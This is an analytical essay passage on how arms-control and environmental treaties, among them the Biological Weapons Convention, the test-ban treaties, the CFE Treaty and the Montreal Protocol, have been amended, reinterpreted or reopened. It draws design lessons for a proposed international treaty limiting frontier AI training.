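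The parties to the Montreal Protocol have kept tightening it for decades without a formal rule that favours tightening over relaxation. They have mostly used its adjustment procedure to bring phase-outs forward, but in 2018 they also used it to allow a few more uses of one group of chemicals, such as maintaining existing fire-protection equipment. This probably did little harm, and the treaty might have lost some goodwill if its rules had made every relaxation nearly impossible.

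Strict rules against loosening would have a drawback in an AI treaty too, because governments may refuse to tighten a limit if they doubt they could ever reverse a mistake. Scher and colleagues also want the restrictions to end eventually, once researchers have a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. Loosening should therefore be harder than tightening but still possible, for example by requiring the agreement of both Council members and a majority of the other parties.

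A rule of this kind also has to cover more than the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the technical body exempt activities from the limit, including self-driving cars, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe, unless the Council vetoes the exemption. The body also keeps the list of approved training methods and can redraw the boundaries of restricted research. It could use any of these powers to relax the treaty considerably without changing the 10^24 threshold. The simplest test would be to treat a change as loosening if it allows any training run or research that the treaty previously prohibited.

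## What does the Biological Weapons Convention show about changing a weapons ban?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no threshold that could go out of date. It opened for signature in April 1972, before biologists published the first experiments joining DNA from different sources, and entered into force in March 1975. UNODA counts 189 parties today. They have never amended the treaty, but they have repeatedly agreed that it covers genetic engineering and whatever else biology makes possible. They have also tried for more than 30 years to add a verification system, without success.

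### A ban with no list

Article I, which the Acronym Institute quotes in full, has two parts. In the first, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The second bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

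Whether the ban covers an agent therefore depends on why someone has it. A laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. If it keeps 100 kilograms, its government needs a peaceful explanation for that amount, and there probably isn't one. This test applies whether or not anthrax is on a list. It would also apply to a virus that somebody designed last month, because Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The test resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, but the BWC has neither schedules nor inspectors.

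Article XII provides for review conferences, and the parties have used these to confirm that the ban covers new scientific developments. In the Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), they agreed that Article I covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", along with their components. They also agreed that it applies to developments in molecular biology, genetic engineering and genome studies. In the Sixth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006), they extended this to every relevant field of science, presumably including work on software that designs toxins.

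These statements added nothing to the treaty's scope, since Article I was already broad enough to cover new techniques. They mainly made it harder for a government to argue that a new technique fell outside it. An amendment listing the new techniques could have done harm by inviting arguments about any technique it left out. A few participants in 1996 still wanted the terms of Article I defined or clarified. Others replied that its descriptive, non-exhaustive approach had served everyone well, according to the chairman's summary in the Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II*.

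This approach makes some violations hard to identify, especially when a government describes its work as "protective". A government can breed a more dangerous strain of a disease and say it needs the strain to test a vaccine, and the treaty gives other governments no reliable way to check whether that is true.

### The word that is missing from Article I

Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons, but neither it nor the treaty's title mentions using them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war, and some delegations in 1996 explained that the BWC's negotiators had meant the new treaty to complement it. Others considered the omission a flaw. Some states had joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. One delegation argued that these reservations might explain the omission, in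 which case it would be uncertain whether the BWC banned use.

On the first day of the 1996 review conference, Iran asked for a special agenda item on its proposal to amend the treaty, according to the Fourth BWC Review Conference's *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996). Iran wanted to add a ban on use to the title and Article I.

The proposal fell under Article XI. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, any party may propose an amendment. Once a majority of the parties have accepted it, it takes effect for them, and each remaining party is bound from the day it accepts. A majority was about 70 of the nearly 140 parties in 1996 and is 95 of the 189 now. But Article XI doesn't specify who adopts the text, at what kind of meeting or by what vote, so delegations had to use the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, which gives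 every party a say.

Nobody at the conference defended the use of biological weapons. The objections to Iran's proposal were about the amendment itself:

- Many participants thought it unnecessary, because a ban on acquiring and keeping the weapons already ruled out using them.
- Some feared that opening one article would expose the others to changes that might weaken the treaty.
- States that did not accept the amendment might appear to condone the use of biological weapons.
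- Governments would have to ratify the change and pass laws to carry it out.

Supporters of an amendment replied that Article XI showed the treaty's drafters had expected to need amendments. They also argued that states should not find it too hard to ratify a simple change that only made an existing ban explicit.

That reply addresses the burden of ratification but not the third objection, which was probably the most serious. As long as the text did not mention use, every party was in the same position, and any party could insist to the others that the ban on use was implied. If half the parties then added an explicit ban, the rest could argue that they had never agreed to one. The amendment could therefore have given a legal basis to the doubt it was meant to remove.

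The conference neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. It encouraged all parties to send their views to the depositaries, the governments that handle the treaty's formal business (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). If a majority of the parties wanted a conference to decide the matter, the depositaries could convene one. Only about 80 parties had come to Geneva, so Iran would have needed requests from almost that many governments. The conference also stated that parties should in principle use Article XI in a way that did not affect the treaty's universality. This statement cannot legally override the majority rule in Article XI, but it discouraged parties from using the rule without near-unanimous support.

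Thirty years later, Article I still does not mention use. The parties to the 1996 conference reaffirmed in its Final Declaration that using biological agents for non-peaceful purposes, "in any way and under any circumstances", is "effectively a violation of Article I", rather than amend the article. The declaration took less than two weeks and needed no ratification.

### What a declaration can and cannot do

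A review conference's declaration can settle what an existing provision means if it amounts to a subsequent agreement among the parties. The Vienna Convention's rule on such agreements applies to the BWC as customary law, because the BWC was concluded before the Vienna Convention entered into force. Not all the parties attended the 1996 conference, and an absent party could argue that it never agreed. That argument gets weaker each time the parties repeat the same reading without objection, as the 103 parties at the 2006 conference did.

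This reading was also easy to accept because a state normally has to possess an agent before it can use it, and it has no peaceful justification for keeping an agent it plans to release as a weapon. The harder case is a state that spreads an agent it never held, for example by bombing an enemy's laboratory. An explicit ban on use might cover this. The declaration covers it only if "acquire or retain" can be read that broadly, because a declaration can interpret those words but not replace them.

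A declaration also cannot reliably create new duties. UNODA distinguishes between understandings that interpret the treaty and those that give guidance on carrying it out. The guidance includes the "confidence-building measures", yearly forms on which governments report their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. The parties agreed to these forms at review conferences, and the 1996 conference urged all parties to submit them. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), a record 95 of the 184 parties had done so by late November 2022. A government that never submits one breaks a political promise but does not clearly violate the treaty.

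The 1996 conference could not change other treaties either. It called reservations to the Geneva Protocol that allowed retaliation "totally incompatible" with the BWC's ban and asked states to withdraw them, but only the states that had made the reservations could do so. In December 2025, Iran's ambassador in Geneva was still calling on states to withdraw the remaining ones (Bahreini, 2025, *Statement before the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*).

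Declarations also depend on consensus at each conference. The 2022 review conference ended without the usual solemn declaration or an article-by-article review. CBW Events considered the loss of the declaration perhaps more important. The earlier statements on use and on new biology still stand because nobody withdrew them. But a treaty that relies on regular reaffirmation can fall out of date when its parties cannot agree, and they may trust each other too little to agree at the conferences where a ban most needs reaffirming.

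### The verification protocol

Clearer wording would not have prevented the BWC's most serious failure. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining, which was illegal under any reading of Article I. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

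Under the treaty, a state that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1981, the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in Laos and Cambodia. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the UN sent two groups of experts to investigate, and neither reached a conclusion. Investigators in such a case need to arrive while the evidence is fresh and have full access to the site and the victims.

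Serious efforts to add verification began in the 1990s. A group of experts met in 1992 and 1993 to study whether verification was technically possible. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding instrument, and negotiations ran from 1995 to 2001. The instrument would have been a protocol, so the negotiators could leave Article I unchanged.

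The negotiators still needed something for inspectors to check. The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) contains proposals that would have required governments to declare certain facilities every year. These included laboratories with the highest level of containment, sites that worked with agents on an agreed list and had equipment to produce them, and plants with fermenters above a specified capacity. Most of this text was still in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators disagree. The proposals combined a ban based on purpose with declarations based on lists and numbers, so a large fermenter would have been legal in itself, but its owner might have had to explain it.

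A footnote in the *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) records two opposing views on defining the terms in Article I. One was that any definition would in effect amend the Convention outside the Article XI amendment procedure, which the Group had no mandate to do. The other was that verification was impossible without definitions, and that definitions would not amend the Convention.

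Both sides had a point, because inspectors cannot easily look for something undefined, and a definition can narrow a ban without changing its text. One draft in the 1999 report tied "hostile purposes" to a state's use of biological agents in another state with which it was not at war. Article I mentions armed conflict separately, so wars would still have been covered. But read literally, the definition would have left out a government's use of disease against its own population, which the undefined phrase arguably covers. A state that wanted to weaken the BWC would have found it much easier to propose such a definition in a protocol than to propose an amendment to Article I.

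The negotiators never settled the question. In July 2001 they had a compromise text from their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a final decision. The United States rejected it on 25 July. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Group that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He added that the United States could not support the text "even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported.

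The parties had decided in 1996 that the Group would adopt its report by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block it. The protocol might have failed even without that refusal, because other governments still had demands of their own. It is also unclear how much the protocol would have achieved. Its supporters expected declarations and visits to make a secret programme riskier to hide, but they did not expect inspectors to prove that a laboratory was innocent. The US government thought that the protocol would do little even to deter a secret programme.

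### The record up to December 2026

Since 2001 the parties have mostly discussed verification without negotiating it. From 2002 they held regular meetings on subjects such as laboratory safety and codes of conduct for scientists. According to *Disputes Mire BWC Review Conference* (Mackby, 2017), even these meetings nearly stopped in 2016, when Iran refused to consider anything else unless the others agreed to resume talks on a protocol. Several governments, including Russia and the United States, had proposed similar scientific bodies to follow advances such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. None of the proposals passed, although almost everyone agreed that the science was moving quickly.

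The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally binding measures", a compromise that lets supporters of a protocol keep asking for one without committing other states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists seven subjects on which the group should make recommendations, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and international cooperation.

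Progress has been slow. The group had hoped to finish in December 2025, but its session that month ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Before its August 2026 session, the group had spent 50 working days on substantive matters, by CBW Events' count (2026). The August session ended on the 21st with a brief procedural report, and the main report's draft reached its seventh revision a few days later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Delegations came closer to agreeing on a body to review new science but remained far apart on transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports. The tenth and last planned session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the group is to report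 to the next review conference in 2027.

The BWC is hard to change partly because the negotiations cover a range of subjects. Article X commits states to cooperate in peaceful biology, and many developing countries regard this as what they get in return for giving up biological weapons. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) therefore covers a mechanism for cooperation as well as measures against weapons. Because the group works by consensus, a proposal that nobody opposes can be held up for years while states argue about a different one. Talks on a frontier AI treaty could easily stall in the same way if states that gave up advanced models expected access to AI's benefits in return.

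### Would a ban based on purpose work for AI?

Drafters of an AI treaty might conclude that they should ban what they fear in general terms and leave out compute thresholds. Article I of the Convention has lasted for more than 50 years without amendment, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP could be badly out of date within two years. A ban on developing superintelligence would not weaken when someone found a more efficient way to train models. A ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control would cover them whether their software was a neural network or something not yet invented.

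The BWC is a less favourable comparison for a ban on superintelligence than it looks, because its prohibition depends on purpose. The same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. People who fear superintelligence think it would be dangerous whoever built it and for whatever reason, so the ban would have to depend on what a system can do. It would have to stop even a company that wanted to use superintelligence to cure cancer. The peaceful-purposes exception that makes Article I workable would therefore defeat a ban on superintelligence.

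Drafters would still face pressure for exceptions. A developer could argue that it had to build a dangerous model to test ways of controlling it, much as a government can say it needs a dangerous strain to test a vaccine. If the treaty allowed this, inspectors would have to judge the developer's motives.

A general ban on superintelligence would also be least clear for models near the threshold, where clarity would matter most. Governments would argue about whether a particular model, perhaps better than any human at mathematics but poor at some other task, was superintelligent. The developer and its government would have strong reasons to say it was not. The BWC avoids this problem because nobody has to decide how hostile a purpose must be before a biological weapon becomes illegal. Review conferences could publish agreed interpretations, as the BWC's have, but those worked because nobody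 wanted to defend biological weapons. A state whose company was close to the threshold would probably block an unfavourable interpretation.

The comparison is closer for autonomous weapons. The second part of Article I bans equipment designed for a hostile use, and a treaty could similarly ban weapons designed to attack without human control. There is no obvious numerical limit that could replace that rule, since computing power is a poor guide to whether a person controls a drone. The main difficulty would be proving a violation, because a controlled drone and an uncontrolled one can be physically identical, and the side that launched the drone normally holds the records needed to tell which it was. Investigators would probably have no better access to those records than the UN's experts had to evidence in Laos and Cambodia.

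### Checking a purpose and checking a number

Quantity limits would work poorly for biological weapons. Suppose a treaty allowed each laboratory one gram of a dangerous bacterium. If the bacteria doubled every half hour and had enough food and space, they would weigh about a tonne after ten hours. Real production is slower, but a legal sample could still become an illegal stockpile before an inspector returned. Equipment isn't reliable evidence of a weapons programme either, because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons.

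Computing power does not multiply in this way. A government with 1,000 AI chips today has 1,000 tomorrow unless it buys or makes more. Large data centres also need a lot of electricity and specialised equipment, so they should be harder to hide than a fermenter, though this would help less if dangerous models no longer needed large data centres. An inspector can estimate how many operations a cluster could have performed in a month without knowing what its owner intended. That number is an imperfect measure of danger and becomes less accurate over time, but states can check it, whereas they have never managed to check purposes under the BWC.

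The BWC's survival without amendment is weak evidence that an AI ban should be written the same way. Article I was as broad in 1979 as it is now, and the Soviet Union was violating it. A text can stay up to date partly because others have to determine whether anyone is obeying it, which is the hardest question, while a compute threshold needs constant revision partly because it is meant to help answer that question.

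Drafters could combine the two, as the Ad Hoc Group was trying to do. The main text would ban developing superintelligence by any method. An annex would set the amount of compute above which developers must declare a training run and admit inspectors. If the threshold became outdated, inspections would miss some runs, but a developer who found a way to build superintelligence below it would still be breaking the treaty, which would not be the case if the treaty banned only runs above the threshold.

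The draft by Scher and colleagues already has some of this structure, but its threshold is itself a prohibition. This is stricter than anything the Ad Hoc Group proposed. It may need to be, since a secret stock of bacteria can be destroyed once inspectors find it, while a trained model can be copied in minutes. Because the threshold is a prohibition, setting it at the wrong number also matters more.

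A treaty that contains both a ban and thresholds should specify how they relate. Otherwise its parties could repeat the argument of 1999, with one side claiming that a new threshold only helps inspectors and the other that it redefines the ban without an amendment. The treaty could remove much of the doubt by stating that staying below a threshold does not make a prohibited activity lawful. It could also let its technical body decide which activities developers must declare, but not how to define superintelligence.

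The harder problem is when to agree on verification. The BWC's founders postponed it, and any participant in the later talks could block it. Even if the talks had succeeded, a government with a secret programme could have stayed out of the protocol. An AI treaty could face the same difficulty, particularly as companies would raise Mahley's objection about confidential information to protect their training methods and models. States that consider inspections essential have the most influence before they ratify, when they can still refuse to join without them. Insisting on inspections may greatly delay the treaty or prevent it altogether. In 1972 the Soviet Union would almost certainly not have accepted inspectors in its laboratories, and a BWC that required them might never have opened for signature.

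## Does reopening a treaty weaken it?

Some of the governments that resisted Iran's proposal to add "use" to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) feared that opening one article would expose the others to amendment. The same fear, that a whole agreement might unravel once its text is open, probably explains why states review arms-control treaties much more often than they revise them. Four agreements from 1968 to 1978, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC, provide for review conferences, and states had held eight of these by the end of 1986. Conferences to revise a multilateral treaty were rare.

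Reopening a treaty could cause four kinds of harm. They are worth separating because each would leave different evidence, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent another.

- Rivals may want something in return. A state that dislikes the treaty might accept a tougher rule only if another rule becomes weaker. The conference papers would then contain counter-proposals, and the final text would be looser somewhere.
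- A proposal may imply that the present text has a gap. If a party asks for an explicit ban on some activity, others can infer that the activity is currently legal. The sign to look for is a government that defends its conduct by pointing to the missing amendment.
- Failure may damage confidence in the original treaty. Parties would withdraw, suspend their obligations or stop attending meetings, and would cite the failed amendment as a reason.
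- States may delay compliance while they wait for new terms. They would miss deadlines or exceed limits, and call the breach temporary.

### The 1991 test-ban conference

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. In August 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed an amendment to ban underground tests too. They were working with Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of national legislators.

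*In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains the amendment rule. The three original parties (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union) must convene a conference if one-third of the parties ask for one, which meant 40 of the 119 parties at the start of 1990. An amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, or 60 in this case, including all three original parties. The treaty does not set rules for running the conference.

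The campaign passed the one-third mark in March 1989, when Tanzania and Papua New Guinea joined it, according to Peace Magazine. Delegates met in New York from 4 to 18 January 1991. The British and US governments had already made clear that they would block any ban on underground tests, so the other delegations proposed a more modest step, which was to have the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, consult governments and to let him reconvene the meeting later. The proposal passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mostly from NATO members, according to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the test-ban negotiations. Britain and the United States cast the two votes against, but they could not veto a procedural decision. According to a later United Nations paper, the delegates could not even agree on a procedure for amending the treaty.

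British ministers said they had voted no because the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was a better forum. According to Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament, one peer suggested in the House of Lords that ministers would do better to admit they wanted to test warheads for the new Trident missile. Britain was planning further tests in Nevada.

The conference does not seem to have harmed the 1963 treaty. Nobody appears to have demanded a return to atmospheric testing in exchange for a wider ban. The proposal could not reveal a gap in the treaty, because everyone already knew that it allowed underground tests. No party left afterwards, and no country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

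The amendment campaign posed more risk to a different treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few months before the New York conference, the amendment's sponsors took their campaign to a review conference of that treaty. In a book on the campaign, Schrag describes a resolution they introduced there to emphasize the link between a full test ban and a substantial extension of the treaty. An amendment campaign can therefore put pressure on an agreement that nobody has proposed to amend.

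The failed conference may even have helped the push for a full test ban. UNIDIR says the option of reconvening it gave non-aligned governments useful leverage over the next few years. The sponsors had also attached a draft verification protocol, which gave diplomats an answer to claims that nobody could police a full ban. But the same history describes France's suspension of testing in April 1992 as the real breakthrough, and the US decision in July 1993 to extend its own suspension as the final impetus. A follow-up meeting of the amendment conference in August 1993 merely coincided with the decision in Geneva to negotiate what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

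The vetoes made the amendment impossible, but they also protected the original text. The United States and Britain could keep the treaty they had, so they had no need to bargain for a weaker one. The frontier AI draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China similar protection, and goes further by giving the other parties no way to force a conference.

### The adapted treaty on conventional forces

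People who fear reopening treaties can most easily cite the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990. It set equal limits on the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Graef notes in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the treaty entered into force in 1992. The parties reopened it twice in the next seven years.

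The earlier change, in May 1996, concerned the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where special limits restricted how Russia could deploy forces on its own territory. It loosened the treaty by applying the original flank limits to a smaller area and allowing Russia more equipment in the rest of the old zone, though Russia's overall total stayed the same. Russia then exceeded even the higher limits and repeatedly called the breach temporary, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The breach is consistent with Russia delaying compliance in the hope of better terms, but Russia was also fighting in Chechnya, inside the flank zone, for much of this period and would probably have kept its forces there anyway.

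The larger change was the Agreement on Adaptation, which the parties signed in Istanbul in November 1999. It would have replaced the limits on two alliances with limits for each country, required a host country's consent to foreign forces, and let new states join. In some ways it was stricter than the original. It would have lowered the combined equipment limit for the treaty's NATO members from 101,697 pieces to 92,678.

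All 30 parties had to ratify the adapted treaty before it could enter into force. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did so between 2000 and 2004, although Ukraine never formally deposited its ratification. NATO members refused to follow until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in a separate political commitment in Istanbul. Russia removed some munitions from Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the dispute over the breakaway regions in both countries continued. A lower threshold for entry into force would not have solved this, because 22 of the 30 parties belonged to NATO in 2007 and even a simple majority would have needed at least eight of them.

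In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty, and it did so that December. In a statement that Russia's ambassador circulated in Geneva (Loshchinin (2007), in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*), the foreign ministry called the 1990 text "hopelessly outdated" and complained that Western governments had kept the adapted version from entering into force for more than seven years.

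### How much did the failed adaptation matter?

The failure to bring the adapted treaty into force mattered more to Russia's case for suspending the CFE Treaty in 2007 than Russia's list of reasons suggests. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) reports that Russia listed six circumstances, with slow ratification only an example within one of them. The others included US deployments in Bulgaria and Romania and the absence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the treaty. But the adapted treaty would have dealt with some of these too. It would have let the Baltic states join, which they could not do under the 1990 treaty because it had no provision for new members. It would also have ended the division into two alliances, which lay behind Russia's complaint about former Warsaw Pact countries joining NATO.

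Some of Russia's other complaints were weaker. Its 2007 statement said that enlargement had taken NATO over the limit for an alliance. The 1990 limits add up to 78,800 pieces of equipment for each side. The 22 NATO members were together entitled to well over that, but in January 2007 they held only 61,281. This suggests that NATO was over the overall limit in what its members were allowed to hold rather than in what they held, though they could still have had an excess in one region or one type of weapon.

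Russia may have had other motives. Hollis notes that many observers saw the suspension as a response to US plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. At an emergency conference in June 2007, 25 of the 30 parties supported NATO's proposals, according to NATO (2007), but Russia did not accept them. A US official quoted in Arms Control Today's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* says Russia was failing to meet all its obligations even before the suspension.

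Russia's later behaviour also suggests that ratification alone would not have been enough for long. Talks to revive the treaty in 2010 and 2011 stalled partly because Russia would not accept the principle of host-country consent, which was in the adapted treaty it had ratified in 2004. Russia had since fought a war with Georgia and still had forces there.

The failed adaptation was probably a minor cause of Russia's withdrawal from the treaty in November 2023. In *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*, Gavrilov (2023), the head of Russia's delegation, again listed the lack of ratification among Russia's reasons, along with NATO's enlargement and transfers of conventional arms. But he called Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's planned entry "the last straw". Russia had not applied the treaty for almost 16 years, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had removed any realistic prospect of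 a return.

The failure to ratify the amendment seems to have contributed substantially to the suspension in 2007 but rather little to the exit. It gave Russia a grievance it could document, since its partners would not ratify a text they had agreed to. This damaged confidence in the original treaty, but the damage came from leaving the amendment unfinished for years. The parties could not have avoided trouble by never starting, because the 1990 text balanced NATO against an alliance that no longer existed. Graef argues that Europe's arms-control agreements became less and less relevant because political differences prevented substantial reform.

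### Treaties that came out stronger

The parties to the Montreal Protocol reopened it within three years and turned a promise to halve the use of CFCs into a complete phase-out. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar success reopening a treaty on nuclear testing. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but the US government put off ratification because it decided it could not rely on unverified Soviet data.

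The two governments renegotiated the treaty's verification protocol between 1987 and 1990. They disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The United States wanted to place cables in the ground near the device and record how quickly the blast crushed them, while the Soviet Union thought distant seismic stations were enough. In 1988 scientists from each country attended a test in the other and tried both methods. A US environmental group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had run seismic stations near the Soviet test site and found that the rock there was much harder than in Nevada. This explained why American seismologists had thought some Soviet tests exceeded the limit.

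The new protocol was far more intrusive, with three seismic stations in each country and on-site inspections of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. It replaced the original 1974 protocol and entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union does not seem to have obtained a higher limit in return, and the findings about the rock probably increased confidence in the original deal.

This is encouraging, but the treaty was an easier case than most because it had only two parties, and they had not yet ratified the text they were changing. The new protocol improved verification but kept the limit at 150 kilotons. UNIDIR judged that the protocol added nothing to the treaty's value for arms control, because that limit was too high to restrict weapons development much. Waiting for better terms also left the treaty unratified for 16 years.

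### Pleas to protect a draft

The fear of reopening was prominent in the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, even though no treaty existed yet and the expert group was still working on draft elements for a possible instrument. In August the ICRC urged governments to preserve the draft elements as a baseline. It said the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon "must not be weakened or reduced in scope" and asked governments to keep the detailed measures on human control.

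Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, made a similar argument. It urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and warned that anything less would undo 12 years of work. Human Rights Watch wanted references to human rights law and a ban on weapons that target people, but said these changes could "wait for negotiations". The ICRC asked for its own additions to be made immediately. One, a rule limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, had been in earlier drafts until the group removed it.

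Both organisations had asked states to keep the requirements on predictability, reliability and traceability. The group's final report left them out, as Brazil later complained, so the worry about losing ground was clearly justified, at least for this text.

But a draft is easier to weaken than a treaty. If governments can't agree to change a treaty, the old text remains in force. If they can't agree on a draft that requires consensus, they may end up with nothing, so the delegation that cares least about the outcome can demand cuts. Britain and the United States could block an amendment in 1991, but they could not have used the conference to remove a clause from the 1963 treaty without the other parties' agreement. The losses in September are therefore good evidence that negotiating by consensus is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that an amendment clause is.

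Human Rights Watch's advice to leave improvements until later also carries a risk. If the draft became a CCW protocol without a ban on targeting people, adding one would require the consensus of the protocol's parties. Adding the ban before adoption would be easier if the reluctant states could be persuaded, and the formal negotiations may be the last good chance to do so.

### Why the record is hard to read

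A handful of cases cannot establish how often reopening a treaty does harm, and the choice of cases affects the answer. Governments are more likely to reopen a treaty that is already in trouble. The CFE Treaty, for example, needed adaptation because its whole structure was obsolete. A simple comparison with treaties that nobody reopened would therefore make amendment look responsible for problems that came before it.

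If governments avoid reopening a treaty when they expect rivals to attack it, the most dangerous attempts never happen, which biases the record in the other direction by making reopening look safer than it is. This caution may have helped protect the BWC, although nobody can know what a conference on Article I would have produced.

The record of environmental treaties gives some reassurance. Bélanger and Morin's figures suggest that parties that have used an amendment procedure once tend to use it again, which would be unlikely if doing so usually damaged their treaty. But states have less to fear from a bad outcome in environmental treaties than in arms control.

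Politics probably matters more than the wording of an amendment clause. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms-control treaties. The study concludes that favourable geopolitical circumstances are essential, and that most successful treaties rest on years or decades of technical preparation. The 1990 testing protocol fits both findings, since the Cold War was ending and the scientists had already tried the equipment. The adapted CFE Treaty had a carefully negotiated text, but no procedure would have resolved the parties' disagreement about where Russian troops could be.

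### Limits on what a conference may change

Drafters can make reopening a treaty less risky by setting a threshold for calling a conference, so that one hostile state cannot reopen the treaty by itself. The one-third rule in the Partial Test Ban Treaty did this, but it allowed a conference that had no chance of adopting the amendment. Also requiring the consent of the states that could veto amendments would have prevented that conference, but those states would then have avoided the pressure it later put on them.

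A treaty could also limit the agenda to the article named in the request. Suppose that 20 of the 60 parties to a frontier AI treaty call a conference to lower its compute threshold. Another government, with five allies, wants to exempt military models from inspection. Under this rule it could propose changes to the threshold but not the exemption, which would need a separate request from 20 parties. Delegates should settle disputes over the agenda by majority vote, with no vetoes. Otherwise one state could block the agenda, or the delegates could spend their time arguing about procedure, as happened in 1991.

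The UN Charter's history offers some support for narrow changes. States have amended the Charter five times since 1945, mostly to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. The Charter also allows for a general conference to review the whole text, but UN members held none in its first 80 years.

An agenda limit would not stop governments from bargaining outside the conference. NATO members tied their ratification of the adapted CFE Treaty to the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova, and no agenda rule could have prevented them from doing so. When an amendment needs every party's consent, each party can demand concessions in return, even ones unrelated to the article under discussion. Agenda limits are more useful when no single state can block the result.

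A strict one-proposal rule can also make a good compromise harder to reach. It would have made the dispute over Novichok agents harder to settle, since that dispute ended when other governments also accepted a version of Russia's list. Drafters could let a conference consider a second proposal if it had independently gained enough support, and require a separate vote on each.

Two short clauses could address other harms from reopening a treaty. The first would state that neither proposing nor rejecting an amendment is evidence of what the existing text means. A party could then propose an explicit ban on a new training method without implying that the existing text allows it. The second would state that existing limits apply in full until a change takes effect. That is already the law, but writing it down would make it harder for a state to excuse a breach by pointing to negotiations.

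A proposal to tighten a compute threshold would give developers a reason to start large training runs before the lower limit applied. The treaty could let the conference freeze new runs above the proposed limit while it deliberated. A freeze should require its own vote, since otherwise a third of the parties could impose a temporary limit on the rest just by asking for a meeting.

Drafters should also set a deadline for ratifying an amendment. If the deadline passed, the parties would have to meet and decide whether to extend it or to renegotiate or drop the amendment. The adapted CFE Treaty had been awaiting ratification for almost eight years when Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty. An earlier deadline might have made both sides look for a compromise while relations were better. It could also have brought on the crisis sooner, because Russian troops would still have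 been in Moldova.

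## What happens when only some states ratify an amendment?

The adapted CFE Treaty needed ratification by all 30 parties and never took effect. Most amendment clauses avoid that outcome by letting an amendment take effect without the states that reject it, but the parties are then bound by different rules. How much harm this does depends on the rule. A state can observe a limit on mines in one war and not in another, but it can't do the same with a limit on AI training, because a model trained above the limit is above it for every country.

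### Which text applies between which states?

In the United Nations' Vienna Convention, Articles 30 and 40 settle the question separately for each pair of states.

| Pair of states | Text that applies between them | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two that ratified the amendment | The amended text | Article 30(4)(a) |
| One that ratified and one that did not | The original text | Articles 40(4) and 30(4)(b) |
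| Two that did not ratify | The original text | The amendment binds neither |
| A later joiner and one that ratified | The amended text | Article 40(5)(a) |
| A later joiner and one that did not | The original text | Article 40(5)(b) |

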